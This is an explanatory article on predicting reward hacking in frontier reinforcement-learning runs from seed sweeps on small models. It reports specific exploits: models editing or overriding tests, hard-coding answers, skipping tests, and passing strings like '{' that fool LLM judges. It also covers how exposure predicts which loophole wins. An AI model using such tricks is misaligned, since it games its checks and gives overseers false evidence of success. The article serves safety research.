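# Predicting reward exploits in frontier training runs from measurements on small models

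## What is measured, and why the largest run is a sample of one

A reward exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns an AI system a high training score without accomplishing the task the score is meant to measure. Language models pick up exploits during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever scored well. On a small model, this stage can take so little compute that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times and count how often it produces an exploit. A frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, usually gets one full training run. Predicting whether that run will produce an exploit therefore means extrapolating from many small runs to a single large one. The first difficulty is that "how often" has several meanings.

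### How reinforcement learning rewards an exploit

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and so defines a distribution over whole outputs. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. At each training step, the policy produces many attempts, called rollouts, at a batch of tasks. A grader scores the rollouts, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. The grader may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, and it usually runs tests on solutions to programming problems.

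The score that drives training is the proxy reward. It stands in for what the developer wants, which no automatic check captures completely. Researchers estimate how far the proxy differs from that goal by using a gold reward, a better measure of the intended task that they keep hidden from training. The gold reward is still imperfect, because hidden tests also miss things.

In the standard example, a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises code) can pass its tests by repairing the program or by deleting the test that exposes the bug. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave competition programming problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and in one version of the set-up let it edit the file of visible tests. They used twelve hidden test cases per problem to check whether the program worked. A rollout that rewrites the visible tests, passes them and fails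 the hidden ones has full proxy reward and no gold reward.

Large models also find reward exploits. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe a frontier training run at OpenAI in which the agent found a bug that let it exit before all the tests had run, and a way to raise an exception that made the testing software skip tests. Both tricks spread to nearly every training environment before staff patched the bugs. In a separate experiment on a weaker model, the researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as the agent had left them but failed once they undid the agent's edits. This rule misses agents that hard-code the expected answers, as the researchers acknowledge, and any count of exploits similarly leaves out those its detector can't catch.

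Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

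When the grader scores only finished outputs, every token in an output gets that output's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A clip on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the policy from moving too far.

Suppose a task is too hard for the model, and one of eight rollouts gets a reward by rewriting the tests. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The exploit gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the seven failed rollouts gets −0.38. If another rollout had solved the task properly, the exploit and the real solution would each have received 1.73, because the formula uses only the rewards.

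The arithmetic also shows roughly how an exploit spreads. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from one prompt equals the group's standard deviation times a direction pointing from the failed outputs towards the successful ones. For a task that only the exploit can pass, the push towards exploiting is therefore weak while exploits are rare, strongest when half the outputs in the group use the exploit, and zero when all of them do. At that point the reward doesn't push the policy away from the exploit either. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the group's standard deviation inflates advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A lone exploit on a hard task is such a case. Some variants of GRPO drop the division.

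Sampling introduces chance. If the starting policy exploits a prompt once in a hundred attempts and never solves it honestly, a group of eight attempts contains an exploit about 8% of the time. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains one about 47% of the time. Group size therefore affects exposure, the expected number of rewarded samples of an exploit per training step. Even with identical settings, the first rewarded exploit can occur at very different steps in two runs, and it may never occur in one of them.

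### Four meanings of exploit frequency

The exploit rate is the share of one model's rollouts that are exploits, measured at one moment. Its denominator needs to be stated, because cheating can be common among passing solutions but rare among all rollouts. Jiang and colleagues report that a penalty based on their monitor cut the cheating share of passing solutions from 82–91% to 1–5%. If a model passed only 10% of its tasks and cheated on 90% of those, its exploit rate over all rollouts would be 9%. Jiang and colleagues also label attempts separately from successes. An agent that tampers with one test but fails another gets no reward, so its rollout counts as an attempt but not toward the exploit rate.

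The exploit-run share is the share of a recipe's training runs that end up dominated by an exploit. A recipe is everything that specifies a run except its random seed: the starting model, the data and their order, and the algorithm and its settings. The seed is the number that sets the random choices, mainly which rollouts the policy samples. To measure the share, researchers run the same recipe with many seeds (a seed sweep). The cutoff for counting a run as "dominated" can determine the result.

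Onset is the training step at which exploits pass a stated share of rollouts. *SimHack* (2026), a study of predicting reward hacking before training begins, found that the initial exploit rate alone does not reliably predict onset, because later training dynamics affect when hacking becomes dominant.

The last quantity does not depend on the course of training. Some of the weight settings that would earn high proxy reward do the task, and others exploit the grader. The quantity is the exploits' share of the total volume of these settings. Landscape probes, which are measurements of the parameter space around a trained model, are attempts to estimate volumes of this kind. The share depends on how one weights different regions of the space. It matches the exploit-run share only if training lands in each region in proportion to its volume, which is a substantial assumption about how training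 works.

Three invented recipes show how easily these numbers come apart. Imagine ten runs of each, all 1,000 steps long.

| Recipe | Exploit rate at the end | Average over runs | Runs above 40% | Runs above 60% | Onset (rate passes 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% in all ten runs | 50% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | step 300 |
| B | 100% in five runs, 0% in five | 50% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | step 300 in five runs |
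| C | 100% in five runs, 0% in five | 50% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | step 900 in five runs |

Pooling all the final rollouts would give a rate of 50% for every recipe. One run of A reveals nearly everything about A, but one run of B produces either a model that exploits consistently or a clean one, and an observer could mistake either for the typical result. Raising the cutoff from 40% to 60% changes A from a recipe that always ends in an exploit to one that never does, without changing the result for B. Recipe C differs from B only in timing, but a researcher who stopped every run at step 500 would find no exploits in C at all. This matters for prediction because small and large runs need not last the same number of steps. The table also doesn't show what share of parameter space the exploiting weights occupy. In recipe B, they could fill a thousandth of the volume and half the runs could still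 end there, if early luck in sampling steers training towards them.

The exploit-run share is the natural measure to ask for when a developer trains a model only once, but it is also the hardest to estimate from a single run.

### Why there is only one large run

The largest run is a sample of one because repeating it would cost too much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in an overview of its findings, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. The estimate relies on vague public statements from xAI, so it could be well off. At that estimate, a modest seed sweep of ten such runs would cost about $4.9 billion.

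*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Developers therefore spend heavily on finding out what will happen before they commit, but they use the money for many different experiments and few repeats of the largest run.

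Waiting for prices to fall is unlikely to help, because as chips get cheaper per operation, developers spend the savings on bigger runs. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training costs were growing two- to threefold a year and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold. At that pace, a small model that used a hundredth of the frontier's compute two years ago now represents 1/2,500 of it.

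Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that studies of how performance changes with model size also usually plot a single run at each size, even though outcomes across seeds can fall into two separate clusters. They studied capabilities, but if exploits behave similarly, a plot with one run per size could show an exploit appearing suddenly when its probability had risen gradually.

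### What a forecast about one run can mean

Before starting the large run it wants to forecast, called the target run, a developer can state a probability that the run will end in an exploit. Let $\theta$ be the target recipe's exploit-run share, the fraction of runs that would end in an exploit if the recipe were run many times. Nobody knows $\theta$, so the sensible forecast for one run is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

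Two forecasters can give the same average for different reasons. One may be sure that $\theta$ is 0.5, so the outcome depends on the seed, as in recipe B. Another may think the recipe either always produces the exploit or never does, with even odds. Both will say 50%, and neither outcome of a single run would show which of them is right. But the first gives a 25% chance that two runs would both end in the exploit, while the second gives 50%. If a run does end in the exploit, the first forecaster has reason to try again with a new seed, while the second should change the recipe.

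One outcome carries little information about $\theta$ itself. If the run ends clean, the usual 95% confidence bound excludes only values of $\theta$ above 0.95. One outcome also can't confirm or refute a forecast other than 0% or 100%, but it can provide evidence for one forecaster over another. If one gave the exploit a 10% chance and the other gave it 40%, a clean run favours the lower forecast by only 1.5 to 1 (0.9 to 0.6), while an exploit favours the higher by 4 to 1. Forecasters earn trust over many forecasts, when exploits occur in about a fifth of the runs to which they gave 20%. There are too few frontier runs to build such a record, so most of the checking has to be done on mid-sized models, where enough runs are affordable.

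A forecaster also has to specify which exploit will appear, in what share of rollouts, and by which step, and should state whether staff may intervene. In the run that Baker and colleagues describe, each of the two widespread exploits declined quickly after the team patched the environment. That run could have confirmed a forecast of when an exploit would begin, but it couldn't test a forecast of the final exploit rate under the original recipe, because the patches had changed the recipe.

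### From small runs to the large one

Researchers have three ways to connect the small counts to the target run. The most familiar is to measure a quantity at several model sizes, fit a curve and extend it. This method has a long record for pretraining loss, the prediction error of a model as it learns from text, but it is fragile even there. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. They found no usable trend when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. Exploit-run share is harder to extrapolate than loss because every point on its curve requires a whole seed sweep.

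Another way is to look for a quantity that stays the same as models grow, so that measuring it once on a small model is enough. This quantity can be an ordering instead of a frequency. If one recipe reaches its onset before another at every size, a developer can use small runs to choose between them without knowing the probability of an exploit in either. But researchers can check that the quantity stays the same only at the sizes they can afford to train for testing, so it may still change at the larger size of the target run.

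The remaining way is to repeat the large run a few times, or to repeat only its reinforcement-learning stage, which avoids training the underlying model again. These replicates require no assumption about how exploits vary with model size. Three clean runs lower the 95% bound on $\theta$ from 0.95 to 0.63. Because an exploit could still occur in more than half of all runs, a few replicates can reveal a common exploit but can't rule out a rare one on their own.

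## Repeating one small run with many seeds

The most direct way to estimate a recipe's exploit-run share is to run it many times, which is cheap on a small model. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) puts the cost of its more expensive runs on a 4-billion-parameter model at about $60 each, so ten runs would cost about $600. Ten seeds is a common choice, and *SimHack* uses ten per model in one part of its dataset, but ten runs leave a wide margin of error on the estimated share.

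### What the seed changes

The seed affects more than the sampling of rollouts. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study that trains small models to locate items on a computer screen, the seed changed which 8,000 prompts each of the three GRPO runs used, the order of those prompts, and the sampling of rollouts. All three runs started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

Sampling matters most while an exploit is rare. One rewarded exploit at step 5 makes the exploit slightly more probable at step 6, so a small early difference between two runs can grow. Problem order can have a similar effect, because an exploit raises reward the most on problems the model can't solve honestly, and some runs have more of these problems early on.

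When researchers train a network from scratch, the seed also sets its initial weights. Reinforcement learning on a language model instead starts from pretrained weights, which are the same in every run. LoRA, which both of the main experiments below used, is a partial exception. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices, half of which conventionally start at random values and the other half at zero. Every run therefore begins with exactly the same policy but may move away from it in a slightly different direction.

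On larger hardware, repeating a run with the same seed can give a different result. Graphics processors can add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding, and a grader that runs as a remote service may also be unpredictable. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending the same request to a commercial model 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies each contained a different program. By contrast, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which trains a very small model on ordinary processors, reproduced its earlier runs to within 10⁻⁸.

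A seed sweep changes only the random seed, so every run starts from the same pretrained model, with the same propensity to exploit. In *WinDOM*, where the models were learning an ordinary skill, accuracy on the main test varied by only 0.9 percentage points between seeds. Final results sometimes vary much more when runs can find an exploit.

### Ten runs with and without a penalty

Jiang and colleagues ran such a sweep on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each prompt showed the model only one of the exercise's tests, and the reward depended on passing that test, with a small deduction for long code. A model could therefore earn the reward by writing a program that only returned the expected answer to the visible test.

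The researchers compared λ = 0 and λ = 10 in the reward $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is the reward from the visible test and $\psi$ is a suspicion score between 0 and 1. To obtain the score, they appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed "Yes" to the model's solution. A probe (a simple classifier) then computed the score from the model's internal activations. With λ at 0, there is no penalty and training is ordinary GRPO. With λ at 10, a score of 0.1 cancels the whole reward for passing.

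Each run lasted 120 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. The researchers then tested the model on 60 other problems. They labelled a run "collapsed" if the model passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of these problems, "hacking" if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on the full set of tests by more than 30 percentage points, and "honest" otherwise. The table shows how many of the 60 problems each model passed on the visible test, and how many it passed on all the tests.

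| Seed | λ = 0: visible / all | End state | λ = 10: visible / all | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 / 1 | hacking | 33 / 23 | honest |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | collapsed | 25 / 14 | honest |
| 2 | 58 / 1 | hacking | 28 / 22 | honest |
| 3 | 56 / 1 | hacking | 28 / 23 | honest |
| 4 | 59 / 1 | hacking | 0 / 0 | collapsed |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | collapsed | 41 / 21 | hacking |
| 6 | 60 / 1 | hacking | 33 / 27 | honest |
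| 7 | 60 / 1 | hacking | 55 / 4 | hacking |
| 8 | 54 / 1 | hacking | 27 / 21 | honest |
| 9 | 5 / 0 | honest | 31 / 16 | honest |

Without the penalty, seven runs ended up hacking, two collapsed and one counted as honest. With it, two hacked, one collapsed and seven counted as honest. The average share of problems for which the solution passed every test rose from about 1% to 28.5%.

The only unpenalised run labelled "honest" is a weak example of honesty. It passed the visible test on five problems but failed at least one hidden test on each. It got the label because it passed so few tests, and Jiang and colleagues note that their labels don't establish honest intent. None of the ten unpenalised runs learned to do the task.

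The count also depends on how collapsed runs are treated. A developer would probably notice a collapsed large run and restart it, so the relevant figure for that developer is seven hacking runs out of the eight that did not collapse. Jiang and colleagues added the collapsed category because unpenalised runs in another version of the experiment solved nothing, and would have looked honest if judged only by the gap between the two pass rates.

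Even a collapse can be temporary. In a longer experiment on Qwen3-8B, which also used a penalty, one run produced empty solutions to all 60 test problems at step 120. By step 240, it passed the visible tests honestly on 17% of the problems.

### A loophole that most runs find

*Steering RL Training* uses LeetCode problems, which resemble programming interview exercises. The grader checks a solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, and the prompt mentions this name. If the solution defines its own `run_tests()`, that function replaces the grader's, so a model can earn full marks by writing a version that checks nothing.

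The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 problems for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems per step, and used three seeds for each set-up. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its outputs. In all the runs without countermeasures, the model began hacking after roughly 80 to 100 steps. On the evaluation problems, where the function had other names, the trained models exploited the loophole about 79% of the time. Another 14% of the time, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

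At a rate of 0.09%, a run with 256 rollouts per step would produce an attempt about once every four steps. Unless training first made attempts rarer, each run would have produced around 18 by step 80. With that many attempts, luck in sampling probably affected when a run began hacking more than whether it did.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a newer version of the experiment for 400 steps with ten seeds, which mainly changed the order of the data. Without a monitor, all ten runs hacked on the standard problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%. On an easier set, of which it solved 49%, only six of ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This fits how GRPO works, since an exploit gains a smaller advantage when honest solutions in its group also earn the reward.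 Extending the runs on the easier set to 800 steps made little difference to the hacking rate, so the four runs that didn't hack don't seem to have just been slow to start.

One reader ran the original code without countermeasures and saw almost no hacking, and no one gave a cause in the public discussion. Another reader did reproduce the exploit, but sped up the process by training partly on outputs from a model that already hacked. An outside attempt can differ from the original in software, hardware or data files as well as seed. If nearly every seed does lead to the exploit, a run with almost no hacking suggests that one of the other factors differed. A written description of the training setup may therefore leave out a setting that determines whether a model learns an exploit.

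The wording of the prompt may be one such setting. In *Steering RL Training*, the model hacked about 21% of the time with a prompt that explained how the tests signal a failure, compared with 79% with the standard prompt. *Steering RL Training* ran this variant only once, so the seed could also explain some of the difference.

### How the cut-off changes the count

To calculate an exploit-run share, researchers have to classify each run as hacking or not, using a cut-off for the gap between the two pass rates. In the unpenalised runs of Jiang and colleagues, the seven hacking runs have gaps of 88 to 98 percentage points, and the other three have gaps of 8 points or less. Any cut-off from 10 to 85 points therefore classifies these runs the same way.

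The penalised runs are more spread out. Seed 5 has a gap of 33 points and counts as hacking, while seed 9 has a gap of 25 and counts as honest. The penalty appears to reduce the number of hacking runs from seven to one with a cut-off of 40 points, to three with 20 points, and to five with 15 points. With ten runs in each group, the drop from seven to five could easily be chance.

The gap is a crude measure. A program with an ordinary bug can pass the visible test and fail a hidden one, which widens the gap just as a hard-coded answer does. The gap also doesn't account for how few tests a model passes overall. If researchers instead measured the share of visible passes that fail the full tests, the "honest" unpenalised run would score 100%, the highest of the twenty runs.

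Wong and colleagues count a model as hacking when its exploits outnumber its correct solutions. This rule is stricter when the problems are easier. A model that exploits in 30% of rollouts counts as hacking if it solves 20% of problems, but not if it solves 49%. Some of the 70-step delay on the easier set could therefore come from the rule. The count of six in ten probably depends less on the rule, because exploits tend to spread to most rollouts once they take hold.

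### What ten runs can show

Suppose $k$ out of $n$ runs end in an exploit. The simplest 95% interval for the exploit-run share $\theta$ is the observed share, $\hat p = k/n$, plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. But if all of ten runs end in an exploit, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* warns that such intervals mislead with only ten seeds and rates close to 0 or 1. It instead uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, but resampling ten identical outcomes also produces no spread.

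The Wilson interval solves this problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of $\theta$. It keeps every value that satisfies

$$|\hat p-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For seven runs in ten, this is 0.64 ± 0.25, or about 40% to 89%.

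| Sweep | Hacking runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, λ = 0 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| Jiang and colleagues, λ = 10 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| *Steering RL Training*, no countermeasures | 3 of 3 | 44–100% |
| Wong and colleagues, standard problems | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Wong and colleagues, easier problems | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

Seven hacking runs in ten is thus compatible with a true hacking rate anywhere from slightly less than half to almost nine in ten. Comparisons between recipes are uncertain too. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the fall from seven hacking runs to two, and 0.09 for ten against six. The rise in honest runs from one to seven is stronger evidence that the penalty worked, with a p-value of about 0.02.

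A count of zero leaves more room for an exploit than it may seem to. The probability that $n$ independent runs all end clean is $(1-\theta)^n$. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of $\theta$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$\theta_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If none of twenty runs shows an exploit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the exploit rate is 13.9%. A recipe that produces an exploit in one run out of eight could therefore produce none in a twenty-seed sweep. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At $60 each, 299 runs would cost about $18,000. A developer could afford that, but most published sweeps use fewer runs.

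These counts also yield a forecast for one more run of the same recipe. If we treat every value of $\theta$ as equally likely before seeing any runs, the probability of an exploit in the next run is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. That is 67% after seven exploits in ten runs and about 4.5% after none in twenty.

Detecting a modest difference between recipes takes many more seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, calculates that confirming a 5-point score improvement takes 16 seeds per recipe, and a 2-point improvement about a hundred. These figures depend on how much scores varied between the guide's own runs. The guide also warns against using variation between steps of one run, or between prompts, in place of variation between runs. Comparing exploit-run shares requires more runs because each run contributes only a yes or a no. Distinguishing a 50% share from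 a 70% share takes roughly 90 runs of each recipe, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Measuring exploit rates instead of counting runs doesn't always help, because the rates can vary widely between seeds. Jiang and colleagues compared two penalties on Qwen3-8B, using sixteen seeds for each. Cheating made up an average of 30% of passing solutions under the first penalty and 39% under the second, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 36 points lower under the first to 18 points higher.

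All these calculations assume that researchers don't choose the number of runs based on the results. Someone who adds seeds until an exploit appears and then stops will tend to overestimate its frequency. *Wrong the Same Way* avoids this by using ten seeds for every condition in its main experiment. One condition had more than ten runs, and the paper excludes the extra ones from all reported statistics.

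### Why runs from one checkpoint are not fully independent

Given a fixed recipe, the rollouts in one run don't affect those in another, so the binomial formulas apply. But all the runs share the training problems and the strengths and habits of their starting model. In the 200-step LeetCode runs, each problem came up about three times on average, and a new seed mainly changed when it came up. The runs are therefore independent evidence about that recipe, but not about recipes that start from other models.

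The starting model can largely determine the outcome. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56% of the answers that the grader accepted were wrong before reinforcement learning began, and 98% were wrong afterward. The share rose in all five seeds, so a sixth would have added little. A second starting model, prepared with a different mix of examples, was a more informative test, and it showed the same pattern.

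The effect is easy to quantify if the question is how often a loophole takes over across many possible starting models. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs that share a checkpoint. Then $n$ seeds from one checkpoint carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs, each from a different checkpoint. If $\rho$ were 0.3, ten seeds would be worth 2.7 independent runs, and a thousand would be worth only 3.3. Five seeds from each of two checkpoints would be worth 4.5, even though they cost the same as ten from one.

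### What a sweep at one size can establish

A sweep can show whether chance affects the outcome for the model it uses. Someone who trained only one of Jiang and colleagues' unpenalised models could have seen hacking, a collapse or a model that passed very little. Mixed results from the same recipe also show which of the two forecasters who gave an exploit a 50% chance was wrong, because one of them expected the recipe to produce it either always or never.

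A sweep doesn't show how common exploits are in general, because researchers choose environments in which they expect to find them. *Steering RL Training* explains that its problems had to be hard enough to induce hacking within a reasonable number of steps. The ten-out-of-ten result in the later version partly reflects this choice.

The interval around a count covers only the variation between seeds. More runs of Qwen3.5-4B would narrow the range of 40% to 89%, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about a model a hundred times larger, whose results might also vary more or less from seed to seed. The LeetCode experiments suggest one reason the share of hacking runs could change with model size. With the same model and loophole, switching to easier problems reduced the number of hacking runs from ten to six. A larger model would find the original problems easier from the start, which could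 also make hacking less likely. But it might try the loophole more often before training, which would increase its exposure to the loophole and could make hacking more likely. A sweep on one model can't estimate the size of either effect.

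## Experiments on which exploits training finds

To work out how a model's size affects its chance of learning an exploit, researchers need to know how training finds exploits in the first place. Reinforcement learning can make an exploit more probable only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it. Exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training, combines these two conditions:

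$$x = N\,p\,a$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $p$ is the propensity (the probability that the starting policy produces the exploit), and $a$ is the probability that the grader accepts it.

Before reinforcement learning begins on a large model, a developer can measure $p$ and $a$ by sampling and grading the model's outputs. The developer would then need small runs only to measure how much exposure an exploit needs before it takes over. If that amount is the same for large models, the developer doesn't need to extrapolate the exploit-run share.

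### Setting exposure by design

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a training run finds. They graded the policy's answers to mathematics problems with language models, called judges, that compared each answer with a reference answer. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Testing a judge by itself reveals such flaws, but not how often a policy will encounter them.

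The researchers collected 14 kinds of degenerate answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and fake system messages. They chose one string of each kind and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it on 471 problems. One judge accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted "{" on 84.7% of them but rarely accepted any other string.

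The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produced such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses were any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03 rewarded responses per step. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the degenerate strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and its share changed between the three seeds. This changed the string's propensity while each judge's acceptance rate for it stayed the same.

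Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight rollouts on each of 32 problems per step. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three seeds and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine others used the remaining three judges on hard problems, and the last three used a policy fine-tuned without any degenerate strings. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled 200 answers to separate problems and counted the wrong answers that the judge accepted. They dated an exploit's onset to the first of two consecutive checks at which its share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value. They called the first exploit to reach onset the run's winner.

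### The exploit with the highest exposure won

Twelve of the 36 runs produced an exploit, and in all twelve the winner was the string with the highest exposure, which is the product of the judge's acceptance rate and the propensity. Ranking the strings by acceptance rate alone would have predicted six of the twelve winners, and ranking them by propensity alone would have predicted two. In five runs, the winner had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

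These twelve successes aren't independent, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned checkpoints. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each from its own checkpoint. They seeded only two strings in each, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which one string had the higher propensity and the other the higher acceptance rate. In one pair, the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, but the policy produced "{" about four times as often, and "{" won both runs that used the pair. In all six runs, the string with the higher exposure won, as the researchers had predicted in writing before training.

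A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. A fine-tuned judge scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

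Exposure also gave some indication of whether a run would produce an exploit at all. In the main runs, every winning exploit had an exposure of at least 1.92 rewarded responses per step. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had a string above that level; 12 of those produced an exploit, and none of the other eight runs did. The researchers chose the level based on the winning exploits, which makes the result look stronger than it should. But they used only the runs with the first four judges to choose it, and it correctly predicted the outcome of eight of the nine runs with the other three.

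In four more runs, the researchers simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one of the strings. Exposure predicted the new winner in three of the four. When the patch removed the original winner, another exploit won only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. A developer who patches only the most exposed loophole may therefore gain little time.

However, exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second exploit reached onset later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most of a group of rollouts, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. An exploit that the judge accepts more often then gets an above-average reward, provided the policy still sometimes produces it. The dominant exploit at the end of a long run may therefore be one that started with fairly low exposure.

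### How exposure relates to onset

Onset came sooner at higher exposures. For the twelve winners, Lyu and colleagues fitted

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log x,$$

where $t$ is the training step at onset and the logarithms are natural. This is close to $t = 280/x$. An exposure of 2 gives an onset near step 138, and an exposure of 8 gives one near step 33. The 90% window around a prediction runs from about half the predicted step to almost twice that step.

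A simple explanation is that an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold. The winning exploits had accumulated 234 to 804 rewarded responses by onset. These accumulated at 1.2 to 2.6 times the exploits' initial exposure, because each reward made the exploit slightly more common.

The six runs with two seeded strings were a partial check. All six onsets fell inside the windows the researchers had recorded beforehand, but they came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. The winning strings had collected a similar number of rewards, 378 to 670, but their share of the rollouts had grown faster. The reward count therefore carried over to the new set-up better than the predicted step did.

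The fit covers a narrow range of exposures. No exploit won below an exposure of 1.92, and no string made up more than 4% of the fine-tuning examples, so exposures rarely went much above ten. Forecasting for an exploit with an exposure of 0.01 would require extending the fitted line far below the data.

### Why exploits took over only on hard problems

All the exploits appeared on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven, even strings with exposures as high as 9.4 never took over. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the only difference was that one run used hard problems and the other used easy ones. An exploit appeared only in the hard run in seven pairs, and no pair had an exploit only in the easy run.

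GRPO accounts for the direction of this difference. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight rollouts in a group, each accepted rollout has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The factor of 7/8 comes from dividing by seven instead of eight to calculate the standard deviation. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

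The judge also rejects an exploit some of the time, and then its advantage is negative. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected push towards an exploit is proportional to

$$\frac{p\,(a-q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

An exploit becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average response. A formula based on this comparison separated the strings that took over from those that didn't slightly better than exposure did. In random pairs with one string of each type, the formula gave the higher score to the string that took over in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The formula also helps explain the one patched run in which exposure predicted the wrong string. The judge accepted the predicted string 30% of the time but accepted 26% of all responses, so producing the string gave the policy almost no benefit.

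The value of $q$ depends on the size of the model. If a judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time, a small model that solves 20% of the problems would learn the exploit, while a larger model that solves 70% of them would tend to unlearn it, even with the same exposure. A developer who extrapolates exposure from one model size to another would therefore also need to measure how often the larger model succeeds honestly. The evidence for this effect is incomplete because the hard and easy problems differed in source as well as difficulty.

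### Rare words that became common

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing and software for training models. The company asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest, and gave higher rewards to stories that contained a secret word not mentioned in the prompt. It used a separate training run for each secret word, with 100 steps and a batch size of 128.

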